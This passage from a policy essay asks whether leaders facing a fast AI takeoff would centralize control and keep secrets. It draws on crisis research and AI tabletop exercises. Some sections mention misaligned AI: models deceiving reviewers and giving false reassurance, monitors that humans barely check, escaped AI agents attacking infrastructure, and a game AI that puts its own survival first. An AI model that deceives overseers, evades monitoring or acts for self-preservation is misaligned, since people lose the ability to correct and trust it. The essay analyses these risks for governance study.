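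Keeping capabilities secret is easiest to defend for a short time. In 2026, a Semafor columnist discussed a White House framework for testing AI that officials do not plan to publish. The columnist conceded that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but thought that early access to new models could give the government a valuable head start on cyberattack and defense, and that this was worth keeping private. This argument supports hiding some abilities until defenders are ready, but not hiding signs that a model is deceiving its developers, since outsiders might help explain them.

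Companies can also make a country less secure by keeping capabilities secret. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, warned in 2026 that companies left a loophole in government testing by deploying undisclosed models internally. The institute wanted companies to tell officials about these models, and its argument is not a reason to tell the public.

The best argument for secrecy about how leaders decide is that negotiators may need privacy to make offers that would be unpopular at home. Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and agreed not to use the bomb without each other's consent. But deterrence requires a rival to know what would provoke a response.

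| Argument | Weights and attack methods | Capabilities | How leaders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No support | No support | No support |
| Clear responsibility | Some, since someone must answer for leaks | Counts against secrecy | Counts against secrecy |
| Preventing theft and misuse | Strong support | Support for a limited time | Support for hiding security plans only |
| Bargaining with rivals | Some, if the secrets are worth trading | Counts against secrecy where deals need inspections | Support during negotiations |

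The case for central command is much stronger than the case for hiding how the commander decides. The need for speed is a reason to have few people decide, but it isn't a reason for secrecy, because a president could choose within an hour and still tell Congress who gave advice and what they recommended. People also can't hold a leader responsible for a choice they never learn about.

### How many people should check the work?

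Even a project with good reasons for secrecy has to decide how many people to let in. Suppose an AI has a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has a 2% chance of catching it and a 0.1% chance of leaking something dangerous (both numbers are invented). If the reviewers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers catches the flaw is 1 − 0.98^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

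| Reviewers | Catch the flaw | Leak | Catch it, with shared blind spots | Leak, after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 3% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 49% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% | 50% | 6% |

Going from 30 reviewers to 100 adds 42 percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw and 7 to the chance of a leak. Going from 100 to 300 adds 13 points to the chance of catching the flaw and 16 to the chance of a leak. If missing the flaw and suffering a leak would do equal harm, expected harm is lowest with about 157 reviewers. The best number falls to about 37 if a leak would be ten times worse than missing the flaw, and rises to about 276 if missing the flaw would be ten times worse than a leak.

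Real reviewers are not independent. They may have studied the same papers and trust the same tests, and a deceptive AI that fools one of them may fool them all. The fourth column assumes that half of all fatal flaws are invisible to everyone in the group, and that each reviewer has a 4% chance of catching each of the remaining flaws. Each person's average chance is still 2%, but the group's chance of catching a flaw can never exceed 50%. Past 100 people, adding more reviewers of the same kind barely improves that chance but makes leaks more likely. A group with this problem needs people who think differently, such as a hostile critic or an expert from another field.

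Vetting reduces the risk of leaks. The last column shows the risk if background checks and monitoring cut each person's chance of leaking to 0.02%. In that case, a leak is less likely from a group of 300 vetted reviewers than from a group of 100 unvetted ones. This weakens the case for a very small group, because the better Aschenbrenner's security works, the more people his project can safely consult. But vetting can make blind spots worse if it leaves a group of similar people, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that many researchers would struggle to get a clearance.

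The risk of adding reviewers also depends on what they could leak. A reviewer who questions a model over a monitored connection may learn what it can do without access to its weights. Developers could let many people test a model this way and restrict the weights to a few. Kokotajlo's compromise relies on the same distinction.

### The critics' reply

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine object to central control even if no secrets leak. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that governments and companies that no longer need people's work would lose their incentive to invest in people. They think Aschenbrenner's Project would give one authority control over both technological progress and economic production. They compare it to the Marxist-Leninist plan for a temporary dictatorship, which was supposed to fade away after the revolution but instead gave Stalin more power. Aschenbrenner likewise expects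 the government to share the technology with private companies once the danger has passed, but Drago and Laine would question what could force it to do so.

They thought such plans were politically impossible when they wrote, but expected a catastrophe caused by AI to change that. Aschenbrenner expects the same sequence. He recalls that US officials dismissed Covid in early 2020, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars within weeks. Both sides expect a crisis to lead to centralization, but they disagree about whether to welcome it.

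Drago and Laine want to make the world harder to attack, which would remove the reason for locking down AI. Their proposals include screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They want governments to fund this work through a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines in the US. Society could then spread powerful AI widely without giving every user the means to cause a disaster.

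The weakness of this plan is that defensive work can take too long. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some organizations leave known software flaws unpatched for years or even decades. A cure also usually takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Drago and Laine expected people working with AI to keep outperforming AI alone for at least a few years, but defenders might not have those years in a fast takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues see restrictions on dangerous AI as a way to gain time for the same kind of defensive work, so the two proposals are partly compatible.

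But restrictions can also compete with defense for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this objection to the US response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for immediate public release. It warns that export controls and limited releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while leaving vulnerable systems unrepaired. If a government restricted access to the best model but neglected to secure its water systems, those systems would be open to attack as soon as a rival built an equivalent model.

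Critics also fear that the justified secrecy would spread. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how leaders who present an issue as an existential threat can justify exceptional measures, a smaller circle of decision-makers, and less debate and oversight. Officials who start by protecting model weights, for good reasons, might later classify advice they had rejected.

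A merger could reduce the number of technical approaches tried as well as the number of people involved. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would have to choose which approaches to develop, whereas competing companies can try several. Some newer calls for government control do not mention secrecy. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for taking AI away from oligarchs, and a secret project would do little to satisfy a demand for public control.

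### What would decide the dispute

Researchers could test part of this disagreement. A developer could plant hidden flaws in a model and give it to many separate teams, some from inside the company and some from other fields. If outsiders caught flaws that every insider missed, that would strengthen the case for a wider group. If every team missed the same flaws, consulting more people would bring little benefit for the added risk. The developer could repeat the test without giving the teams the weights, to learn how much reviewers can find without them.

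The value of secrecy depends on how long secrets last. If spies already have most of what the companies know, hiding it from American scientists and legislators does a lot of harm for little benefit. If a few months' advantage would let a country win a race or avoid one, even an imperfect secret could be worth keeping. Outsiders cannot easily find out which is true, because intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know about thefts.

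Whether the problem is familiar also matters. Security agencies have decades of experience guarding buildings and vetting staff, but judging whether a new AI is trustworthy is a new problem. A project could therefore reasonably be closed about its security and open about its safety tests.

The hardest question is whether the people in charge would give up some of their lead to reduce risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10% rather than fall behind. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if its commander would delay for months because of an ambiguous test result, even while believing that China was close behind.

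## The view that leaders would drift, gamble or open up instead

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a closed inner circle would do harm, but both expect one to form. Others doubt that one would form. In some experiments and past crises, leaders listened more or left decisions to people below them. Leaders might also gamble on a prize, fail to notice an emergency, or use AI advisers to take in more information than any human staff could give them.

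### Two experiments on groups under threat

An early test supported only half of threat-rigidity theory. In *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups playing a management simulation called Tycoon. Groups under threat processed less information, as the theory predicts, but influence did not become more centralized.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found the opposite of centralization. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and gave each a teammate on a television screen, who was actually a recording. The teammate was either "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked the student, or "Seaman Webster", whom the student outranked. The experimenters told some of the students that only their own score would count for the team and that tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a drill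 that sailors knew and disliked, though no gas was used.

On each of 25 slides, the students judged which of two checkerboard patterns had more white. They then saw their teammate's answer and gave a final one. The slides had no right answer and the teammate usually disagreed, so the experiment measured how often students stuck to their own view.

| Student's rank | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, under stress |
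|---|---|---|
| Below the teammate | 57% | 41% |
| Above the teammate | 73% | 60% |

Stress made both senior and junior students more willing to defer to their teammates. Senior students took their junior teammate's answer in 27% of disagreements when calm and about 40% under stress. If stress had centralized authority, they would have taken it less often. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress want to check their judgment against someone else's or share the blame if things go wrong, and the head of an AI company could have both motives.

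The result may not apply to a company or a government. In a pair, a teammate is the only source of advice, and Driskell and Salas accepted that the head of a large organization might still centralize and rely on a few trusted subordinates. The students also couldn't prevent the gas by answering well, whereas a company head might hope to end a threat by making the right decision.

The recorded teammate also always gave an opinion, which real subordinates may not do. Junior students deferred even more under stress than when calm. Driskell and Salas cite a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing, and 25% of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over. So even if stress makes leaders more willing to listen, their staff may speak up less.

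Groups can also decide badly without centralizing. Rempel and Fisher (1997) found in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* that groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not their members had grown closer. Together with the Tycoon result, this makes the theory's claim about information more credible than its claim about control. Kokotajlo's fear that a small group would miss a misaligned AI depends mostly on the claim about information.

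### Crises that pushed decisions downward

The crisis researchers Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin revised the crisis-centralization thesis in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008). They agreed that authority often moves to the top in a crisis, but they thought the thesis drew heavily on studies of international confrontations, which focused on presidents, monarchs and their advisers. They looked at a wider range of crises and found several other patterns.

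Lack of time can lead to informal decentralization, in which people lower down take over decisions that the rules give to their superiors. In the Netherlands in the early 1980s, a police commander who needed reinforcements had to send a request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who consulted the Home Office. This was too slow during a riot, so commanders called other forces directly and got permission afterward.

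Overload at the top can have the same effect. In December 1975, Dutch ministers had been dealing with a train hijacking for two days when sympathizers of the hijackers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. National plans called for central control of terrorist incidents, but the mayor of Amsterdam was given a leading role in handling the consulate seizure. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, President Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal and left much of the American response to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser.

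A fast takeoff could overload leaders in the same way, since a company might face a theft, a misbehaving model and a summons from Congress in one week. An engineer might then have to decide, before the chief executive had heard about the problem, whether to disconnect the model. But decisions can be decentralized without becoming more open, as in 1973, when Kissinger's role moved power from one person to another without bringing in any outsiders.

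Governments sometimes plan to decentralize in a crisis. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy strike disables Washington, so that the country can still respond without its leaders.

In other crises, nobody takes control. Agencies may fight over budgets and credit, as the US armed services did when planning the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Leaders may avoid making a decision or be unable to make one. The Chernobyl disaster caught many Western European governments off guard, and they responded in great confusion.

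Under the 1981 threat-rigidity model, control can loosen when people blame their own leaders, as OpenAI's staff blamed the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. But the Dutch police faced an outside threat and expected to overcome it, so the model would have predicted tighter control. The 1993 article doesn't report how common such exceptions are. Hermann and Dayton's later figures suggest they are frequent, since authority did not move to the top in 39% of the crises that leaders found both surprising and urgent.

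### A prize worth gambling for

Some AI leaders, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, talk about rapid progress mainly as an opportunity. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that only hubris or insanity could make someone think the technology carries no risk, but also called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. In October 2026, he told economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting to expect significant, rapid change. The speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), was mostly about how humanity could share the benefits.

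Executives who warn officials in public are being more open than the theory would predict for threatened leaders. But public speeches are weak evidence of what executives think in private, and a company that sells AI has reasons to emphasize the benefits.

An opportunity would not necessarily make leaders reckless. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses.

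Suppose a company can either accept a certain loss of $10 billion or rush out a new model, with an even chance of losing $20 billion or nothing. The average loss is $10 billion either way. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory, the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to the power 0.88. The certain loss scores 10^0.88 = 7.6, while the gamble scores 0.5 × 20^0.88 = 7.0. The gamble hurts less, so the company takes it. If the same sums were gains, a higher score would be better, and the company would take the certain $10 billion.

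On this theory, a company is most likely to gamble if it is behind, or if it already counts the prize as its own and would feel anything less as a loss. A company comfortably in the lead should be more careful.

Business data give this some support. Companies with lower returns often have riskier returns. This pattern is known as Bowman's paradox because investors normally expect more risk to bring higher returns. Researchers have attributed it to managers taking bigger chances when they are doing badly. Roger Hall, a management researcher at the University of Manitoba, saw similar results among teams running simulated magazine publishers, but suggested that the results might come from how groups learn and adapt their decisions.

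A leader who first sees an opportunity may later stop seeing it that way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, explains why holding back means giving up more speed as AI does more of the work. Research can go only as fast as its slowest stage. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

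Each task that people keep would therefore slow the company more as the others were automated. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait would make those sessions five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2). A less careful rival may catch up with a company that keeps people in the process for safety, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that even conscientious competitors may lower their standards to keep pace. The company would then be at risk of losing the prize, so threat-rigidity theory would apply again.

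Gambling and rigidity can also look alike. The response that AI companies have learned best is to train a more capable model and release it. A frightened leader who did this faster would be taking a bigger risk while still following a familiar routine. An unfamiliar gamble, such as merging with a rival or stopping all training to work on alignment, would be better evidence against threat-rigidity.

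### Leaders who see no emergency

Many well-informed people don't expect a fast takeoff soon, and leaders who agree with them may see no threat to react to. In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

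They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself without more chips or new data. This self-improvement might compress ten years of progress into six months, or it might stall early. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it would continue.

Erdil's forecast doesn't justify ignoring the problem. He and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. A head of government who planned only for 2040 would neglect a one-in-five chance of upheaval in little more than two years. Erdil also seems to have shortened his forecast, although AGI and full automation are not quite the same milestone. In a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed the view that AGI was three decades away.

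Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said this framework was right unless and until something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

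New technology takes time to spread through the economy, so the view may be right about jobs, but leaders would still face the risk that a dangerous model could do harm from inside the company that built it. Leaders who accept Narayanan's framework also need to know when this pattern of slow spread has ended, and it may end gradually.

Pistillo and colleagues report that AI capabilities double about every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow by 19% between monthly briefings (2^(1/4) = 1.19), which might not seem alarming, but they would grow eightfold in a year. Forethought's researchers call this the "boiling the frog" problem, because modest steps make it hard for people to agree that something serious is happening.

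Daily experience with AI may mislead officials too. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers a reader who uses AI constantly at work and sees nothing like a takeoff. Patel agrees that current models are less productive because they lack some basic learning abilities, and he thinks it naive to expect them to automate all office work. AI research could therefore accelerate while a government office using the same models hardly changes.

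Existing law could also encourage delay. 't Hart and colleagues noted that central governments may be reluctant to take responsibility for disasters that don't meet the legal definition of one. An intelligence explosion inside a private company would probably not meet that definition, at least until someone got hurt.

Drift may only postpone the reaction that threat-rigidity predicts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. After three months of debate and rapid AI progress, he expected it by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027. A president could change position just as quickly after a single frightening demonstration.

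Kokotajlo expects this to happen to governments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he predicted that governments would eventually see another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they see a rival's nuclear program. Leaders who recognized the threat late would have less time to consult anyone and fewer plans ready, so they might become more rigid than leaders who had worried from the start.

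### What AI advisers could change

Threat-rigidity theory dates from a time when all advisers were human. Within minutes, an AI can now read every report a leader has no time for, list options that staff left out, and argue against the leader's favorite plan. If AI advisers were good enough, a leader could take in more information during a crisis than in a normal week.

Kokotajlo expects fear of leaks to keep outside experts away. AI advisers might also reduce that fear, since an AI running on the government's own secure computers would have no contacts in the press. Spies could still steal the records, and a misaligned AI could give bad advice on purpose.

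Leaders would have to want this advice, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that officials could already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers based on personal ties, loyalty and ideology. They might ignore AI advice they disliked, or prefer a model that flattered them. Many civil servants may also lack access to the best models. In 2025 the Forethought paper noted that those doing sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the best ones available to the public.

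Good advice can also lose its caveats before it reaches leaders. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst concludes with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. After several summaries, the executive reads only that option A is optimal. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the executive no longer knows what could make the plan fail.

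The same could happen to the results of a safety test. Researchers might find that a model is safe for internal use as long as it doesn't realize when it is being tested, but the chief executive might read only that it is safe. If four successive summaries each had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of keeping the caveat, it would reach the chief executive only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

Hill offers a theory but has not measured how often this happens. Human staff lose caveats too, but AI can produce more summaries, faster, and make each one look complete. A leader could also use AI to solve the problem by asking it to carry every caveat forward or find the original report. Still, a leader could lose important information without feeling threatened.

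### When advice becomes control

An AI that helps people make decisions may gradually start making them itself. Pistillo and colleagues call this handoff, and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and made the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But in one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a person was setting the direction.

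People already review very little AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of it a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read between one in a million and one in two million overall. The staff depend on AI to find the cases that matter, though much of the activity is probably routine and reading more of it at random might reveal little.

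In a handoff, influence passes to AI, even if the chief executive still signs every approval. Threat-rigidity predicts that it would pass to senior people instead. Pistillo and colleagues fear that reviewers who can't keep up will either approve work they don't understand or ask more AI to review it. They also note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A leader could therefore follow a misaligned AI's advice without knowing it.

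Leaders might instead put off hard decisions until a better AI can help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this approach for some problems, but argues that others must be dealt with sooner. For example, someone could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to help. New treaties and institutions can also take years to negotiate, however good the advice.

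Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. A country that already had superintelligence would have little reason to share. If leaders waited until then to consult an AI, it could describe the best agreement but be too late to get both countries to sign it.

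### One adviser for everyone

A leader who asks a thousand copies of an AI for advice may get only one opinion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three top models, in which case about ten minds would decide almost everything.

Whether this would narrow the advice depends on how often the advisers make the same mistakes. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r* (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), averaging their estimates reduces error as much as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates.

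Take an invented example in which the correlation is 0.9 between copies of one model and 0.3 between five human experts. A thousand copies would be worth about 1.1 independent advisers, and the five experts about 2.3. With these numbers, the AI could still give the better answer if each copy's typical error were less than about 70% of a human expert's.

A shared adviser could therefore improve each leader's decisions, by helping them consider more options, and still make the whole system more fragile. If the company, the White House and the agency that checks the company all used the same model, one blind spot could mislead all three, and they might take their agreement as confirmation. The danger would be greatest when they asked the model about itself or its successor, because a misaligned model would give all of them the same false reassurance.

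Using several models would help only if they were really different. Hill points out that separate systems may rely on the same data or share a mistaken premise. He also notes that asking an AI to argue the opposite case may produce objections that depend on the same model and sources as the original argument. Someone with separate evidence, such as an engineer who has watched the model misbehave, may add more than another thousand copies of the model.

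Counting advisers would therefore be a poor way to tell whether leaders had become closed. A chief executive who talked to three people and a thousand AI agents might be better informed than one who talked to thirty people, but the agents might also all make the same error.

### How to tell these views apart

Each alternative predicts something that threat-rigidity does not.

| Alternative | What it predicts | What threat-rigidity predicts |
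|---|---|---|
| Listening more | Leaders under pressure ask for more opinions and change their minds more often. | Leaders consult fewer people and consider fewer options. |
| Decentralization or paralysis | Junior staff act first and get permission later, agencies compete, or nobody decides. | A few senior people take over the decision. |
| Gambling | Leaders try something risky and unfamiliar, especially if they are behind. | Leaders do more of what has worked before. |
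| Seeing no emergency | Consultation and procedures stay the same as capabilities rise. | Leaders become closed soon after they see a threat. |
| AI advisers and handoff | Leaders get more information from fewer people, and AI makes more of the decisions. | Leaders get less information, and senior people make more of the decisions. |

These predictions can all come true at different times in the same organization. A government might ignore the problem for a year, panic after a cyberattack and then let an AI plan its response. Observers would need to record who made each decision, what the decision-makers knew and when they first saw a threat. Otherwise, observers might blame rigidity for mistakes that leaders made before they saw a threat.

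## What crisis simulations about advanced AI show

Researchers can't yet observe how leaders respond to a fast takeoff, so some run simulations with officials. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, calls its exercises "Day After AGI". RAND's Rich Girven says it had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios when it published its first results in October 2025, and that the aim is to prepare for a crisis, not predict one. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have begun planning for "day after" scenarios of their own.

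Players in RAND's exercises mostly wanted more information and help, which is the opposite of what threat-rigidity theory predicts. Some also wanted to bypass normal procedures.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as a simulated two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the President in a crisis. Players didn't have to prepare. A facilitator acted as National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the group. The players then discussed options from their fictional staffs and recommended what the President should do.

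In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

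All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the answer would determine the response. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the US might want China in a broad coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, the two countries would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players also looked for no-regret actions, which would be worth taking whatever the crisis turned out to be. One example was isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

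Players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, which machines were most vulnerable, and whether the government could shut those machines down without shutting down everything else. Many pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need help from AI labs to analyze the attack. It would also need data from the owners of the affected networks. Players didn't know which infrastructure to protect first, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors.

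In the second turn, every group looked for ways to attack the AI, from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also said that international cooperation would be vital and a back channel to China would help. Players wished the government had written several plans in advance.

### How the behavior fits the three predictions

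| Prediction | Behavior that fits | Behavior that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower counsel | No clear example | Players wanted help from AI labs, network owners, other countries and even China. |
| Less information | Only two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. | All four groups asked for more evidence about the attack and the options for stopping it. |
| Familiar playbooks | Players started with an existing official list and looked for ways to deter rival states. | Players considered several culprits and asked for new rules for dealing with a rogue AI. |

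The many requests for information are weaker evidence than they seem. RAND wanted to learn what judgments players were trying to make and what they needed to know, so its notetakers listened for such requests. They did not count the questions that players failed to ask. Players also lose nothing by asking for information in a game, whereas a real official loses time waiting for an answer.

Using the Homeland Security list was a familiar response but not clearly a rigid one, because players treated the list as a starting point and asked for more detail about which systems were most at risk. A rigid group would have been more likely to protect everything on the list and ignore anything missing from it, such as a factory full of networked robots.

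Fear influenced what players were willing to do. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favor disruptive preventive measures and more aggressive responses. A leader could become more aggressive while still consulting widely.

### Bypassing procedure to win a race

RAND's players came closest to constriction of control in a scenario about a race with China, called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025; RAND gives the reports in this series the same main title) describes six runs of it. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the US government for support.

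Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The government could carry it out only by bypassing its traditional processes, though a calm leader who was short of time might also bypass them.

Other players worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. This disagreement is weak evidence against threat-rigidity theory, which predicts that members of a threatened group will press one another to agree. Some of the disagreement may have been between players in different sessions, though.

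Players proposed many familiar ways to speed up American companies, such as investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. The government would then share more information with company leaders but not with the public, much as Kokotajlo expects.

Players in another scenario wanted to collect more information and guard it more closely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, but they also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and saw a tension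 between security and scientific progress. A government that monitored hospitals closely but kept the results secret would not fit the theory, because its own leaders would be well informed.

### When the government had backed the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure. In the second turn, a competing model with similar abilities and few safeguards appeared. Its weights were public, so the government had nobody to pressure.

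Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. This supports the view that leaders may drift at first. Players also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, so their information was restricted before anyone felt threatened. A more open-minded cabinet would have had the same problem.

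The officials considered whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small network of trusted allies or broadly, even with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

This scenario could help test a neglected prediction of the 1981 model, that control loosens when a group blames itself. Officials who had funded FlowGPT had some reason to blame themselves. RAND could rerun the exercise with a foreign developer to see whether ministers defer more to their head of government when they can blame someone else.

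Slow governments might also leave more of the response to others. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) drew on interviews, earlier research and five tabletop exercises. It concluded that governments alone were unlikely to manage the risks in time, and that companies, insurers, unions and community groups could take on part of the work. For example, AI developers could create formal routes for escalating concerns, and large customers could make safety a condition of purchase. These are recommendations, so they don't show that power would spread out in a crisis.

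### Secrecy and races in Intelligence Rising

Players kept far more secrets in Intelligence Rising, a game that lets them act in private. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort, and can hide either from its rivals. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

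Most games involved deception. A company might sign a treaty to hold back its research until safety work was complete, then continue in secret. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it internally. No team delayed deployment of the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Some players did pause development earlier, and those games often went better.

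Government teams relied on familiar responses. Some still worked on misinformation and data governance while companies automated jobs on a large scale or approached the most advanced AI. Facilitators found that these teams often struggled to devise inventive regulations and usually reacted to the most recent problem instead of preparing for later ones.

The game's rules partly explain why governments fell behind. Teams could take only two policy actions every two years, and the designers deliberately let companies race ahead of governments that failed to plan. Many players were students, trainees or researchers, so their lack of ideas may reflect inexperience in government. The governments were also slow throughout the game, whereas threat-rigidity theory predicts that they would become less inventive as the danger grew.

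Centralization tended to come late in the simulations. Chinese teams often took over their companies, while American teams more often formed partnerships in which the companies kept the final decision to deploy. But facilitators usually made an American team pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts, before it could nationalize a company, so the difference between the two countries was partly an assumption built into the simulations.

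Talks that began near the end of a game rarely produced terms that satisfied both countries, and players often broke agreements they had drafted in a hurry. The best outcomes came when players recognized the danger early and built up trust. This fits the warning that leaders who put off decisions may leave themselves with worse choices.

All of these findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the study. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory for the rest.

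### A defense that only looked rigid

In July 2026, members of two House committees played a game in which they defended the US against an AI agent playing China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, organized the game and described it in *Red Kraken*. The two sides placed tokens on ten targets, from ports to logistics software. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the American team kept defending a broad range of targets, while the AI concentrated on weak points. The Americans seem to have stuck to a failing plan.

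But spreading out can be the best defense under such rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an invented number), the ten targets are equally valuable and the attacker moves second. If the defender puts three tokens on each target, the attacker needs six to win one, so it can win five. No other defense does better, because the attacker would always need 60 tokens to win all ten targets (30 to match the defender's, plus three extra on each target). It therefore never needs more than 30 to win the five least defended.

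The Americans may still have made a mistake, because a few ports could matter more than everything else in a war over Taiwan. But counting every repeated choice as rigidity would sometimes mislabel a sensible strategy.

### Games with a fixed cast

The AI Futures Project assumes a fast takeoff in its exercises. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one with about a dozen people around a table, including players in the roles of US President and chief of staff. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

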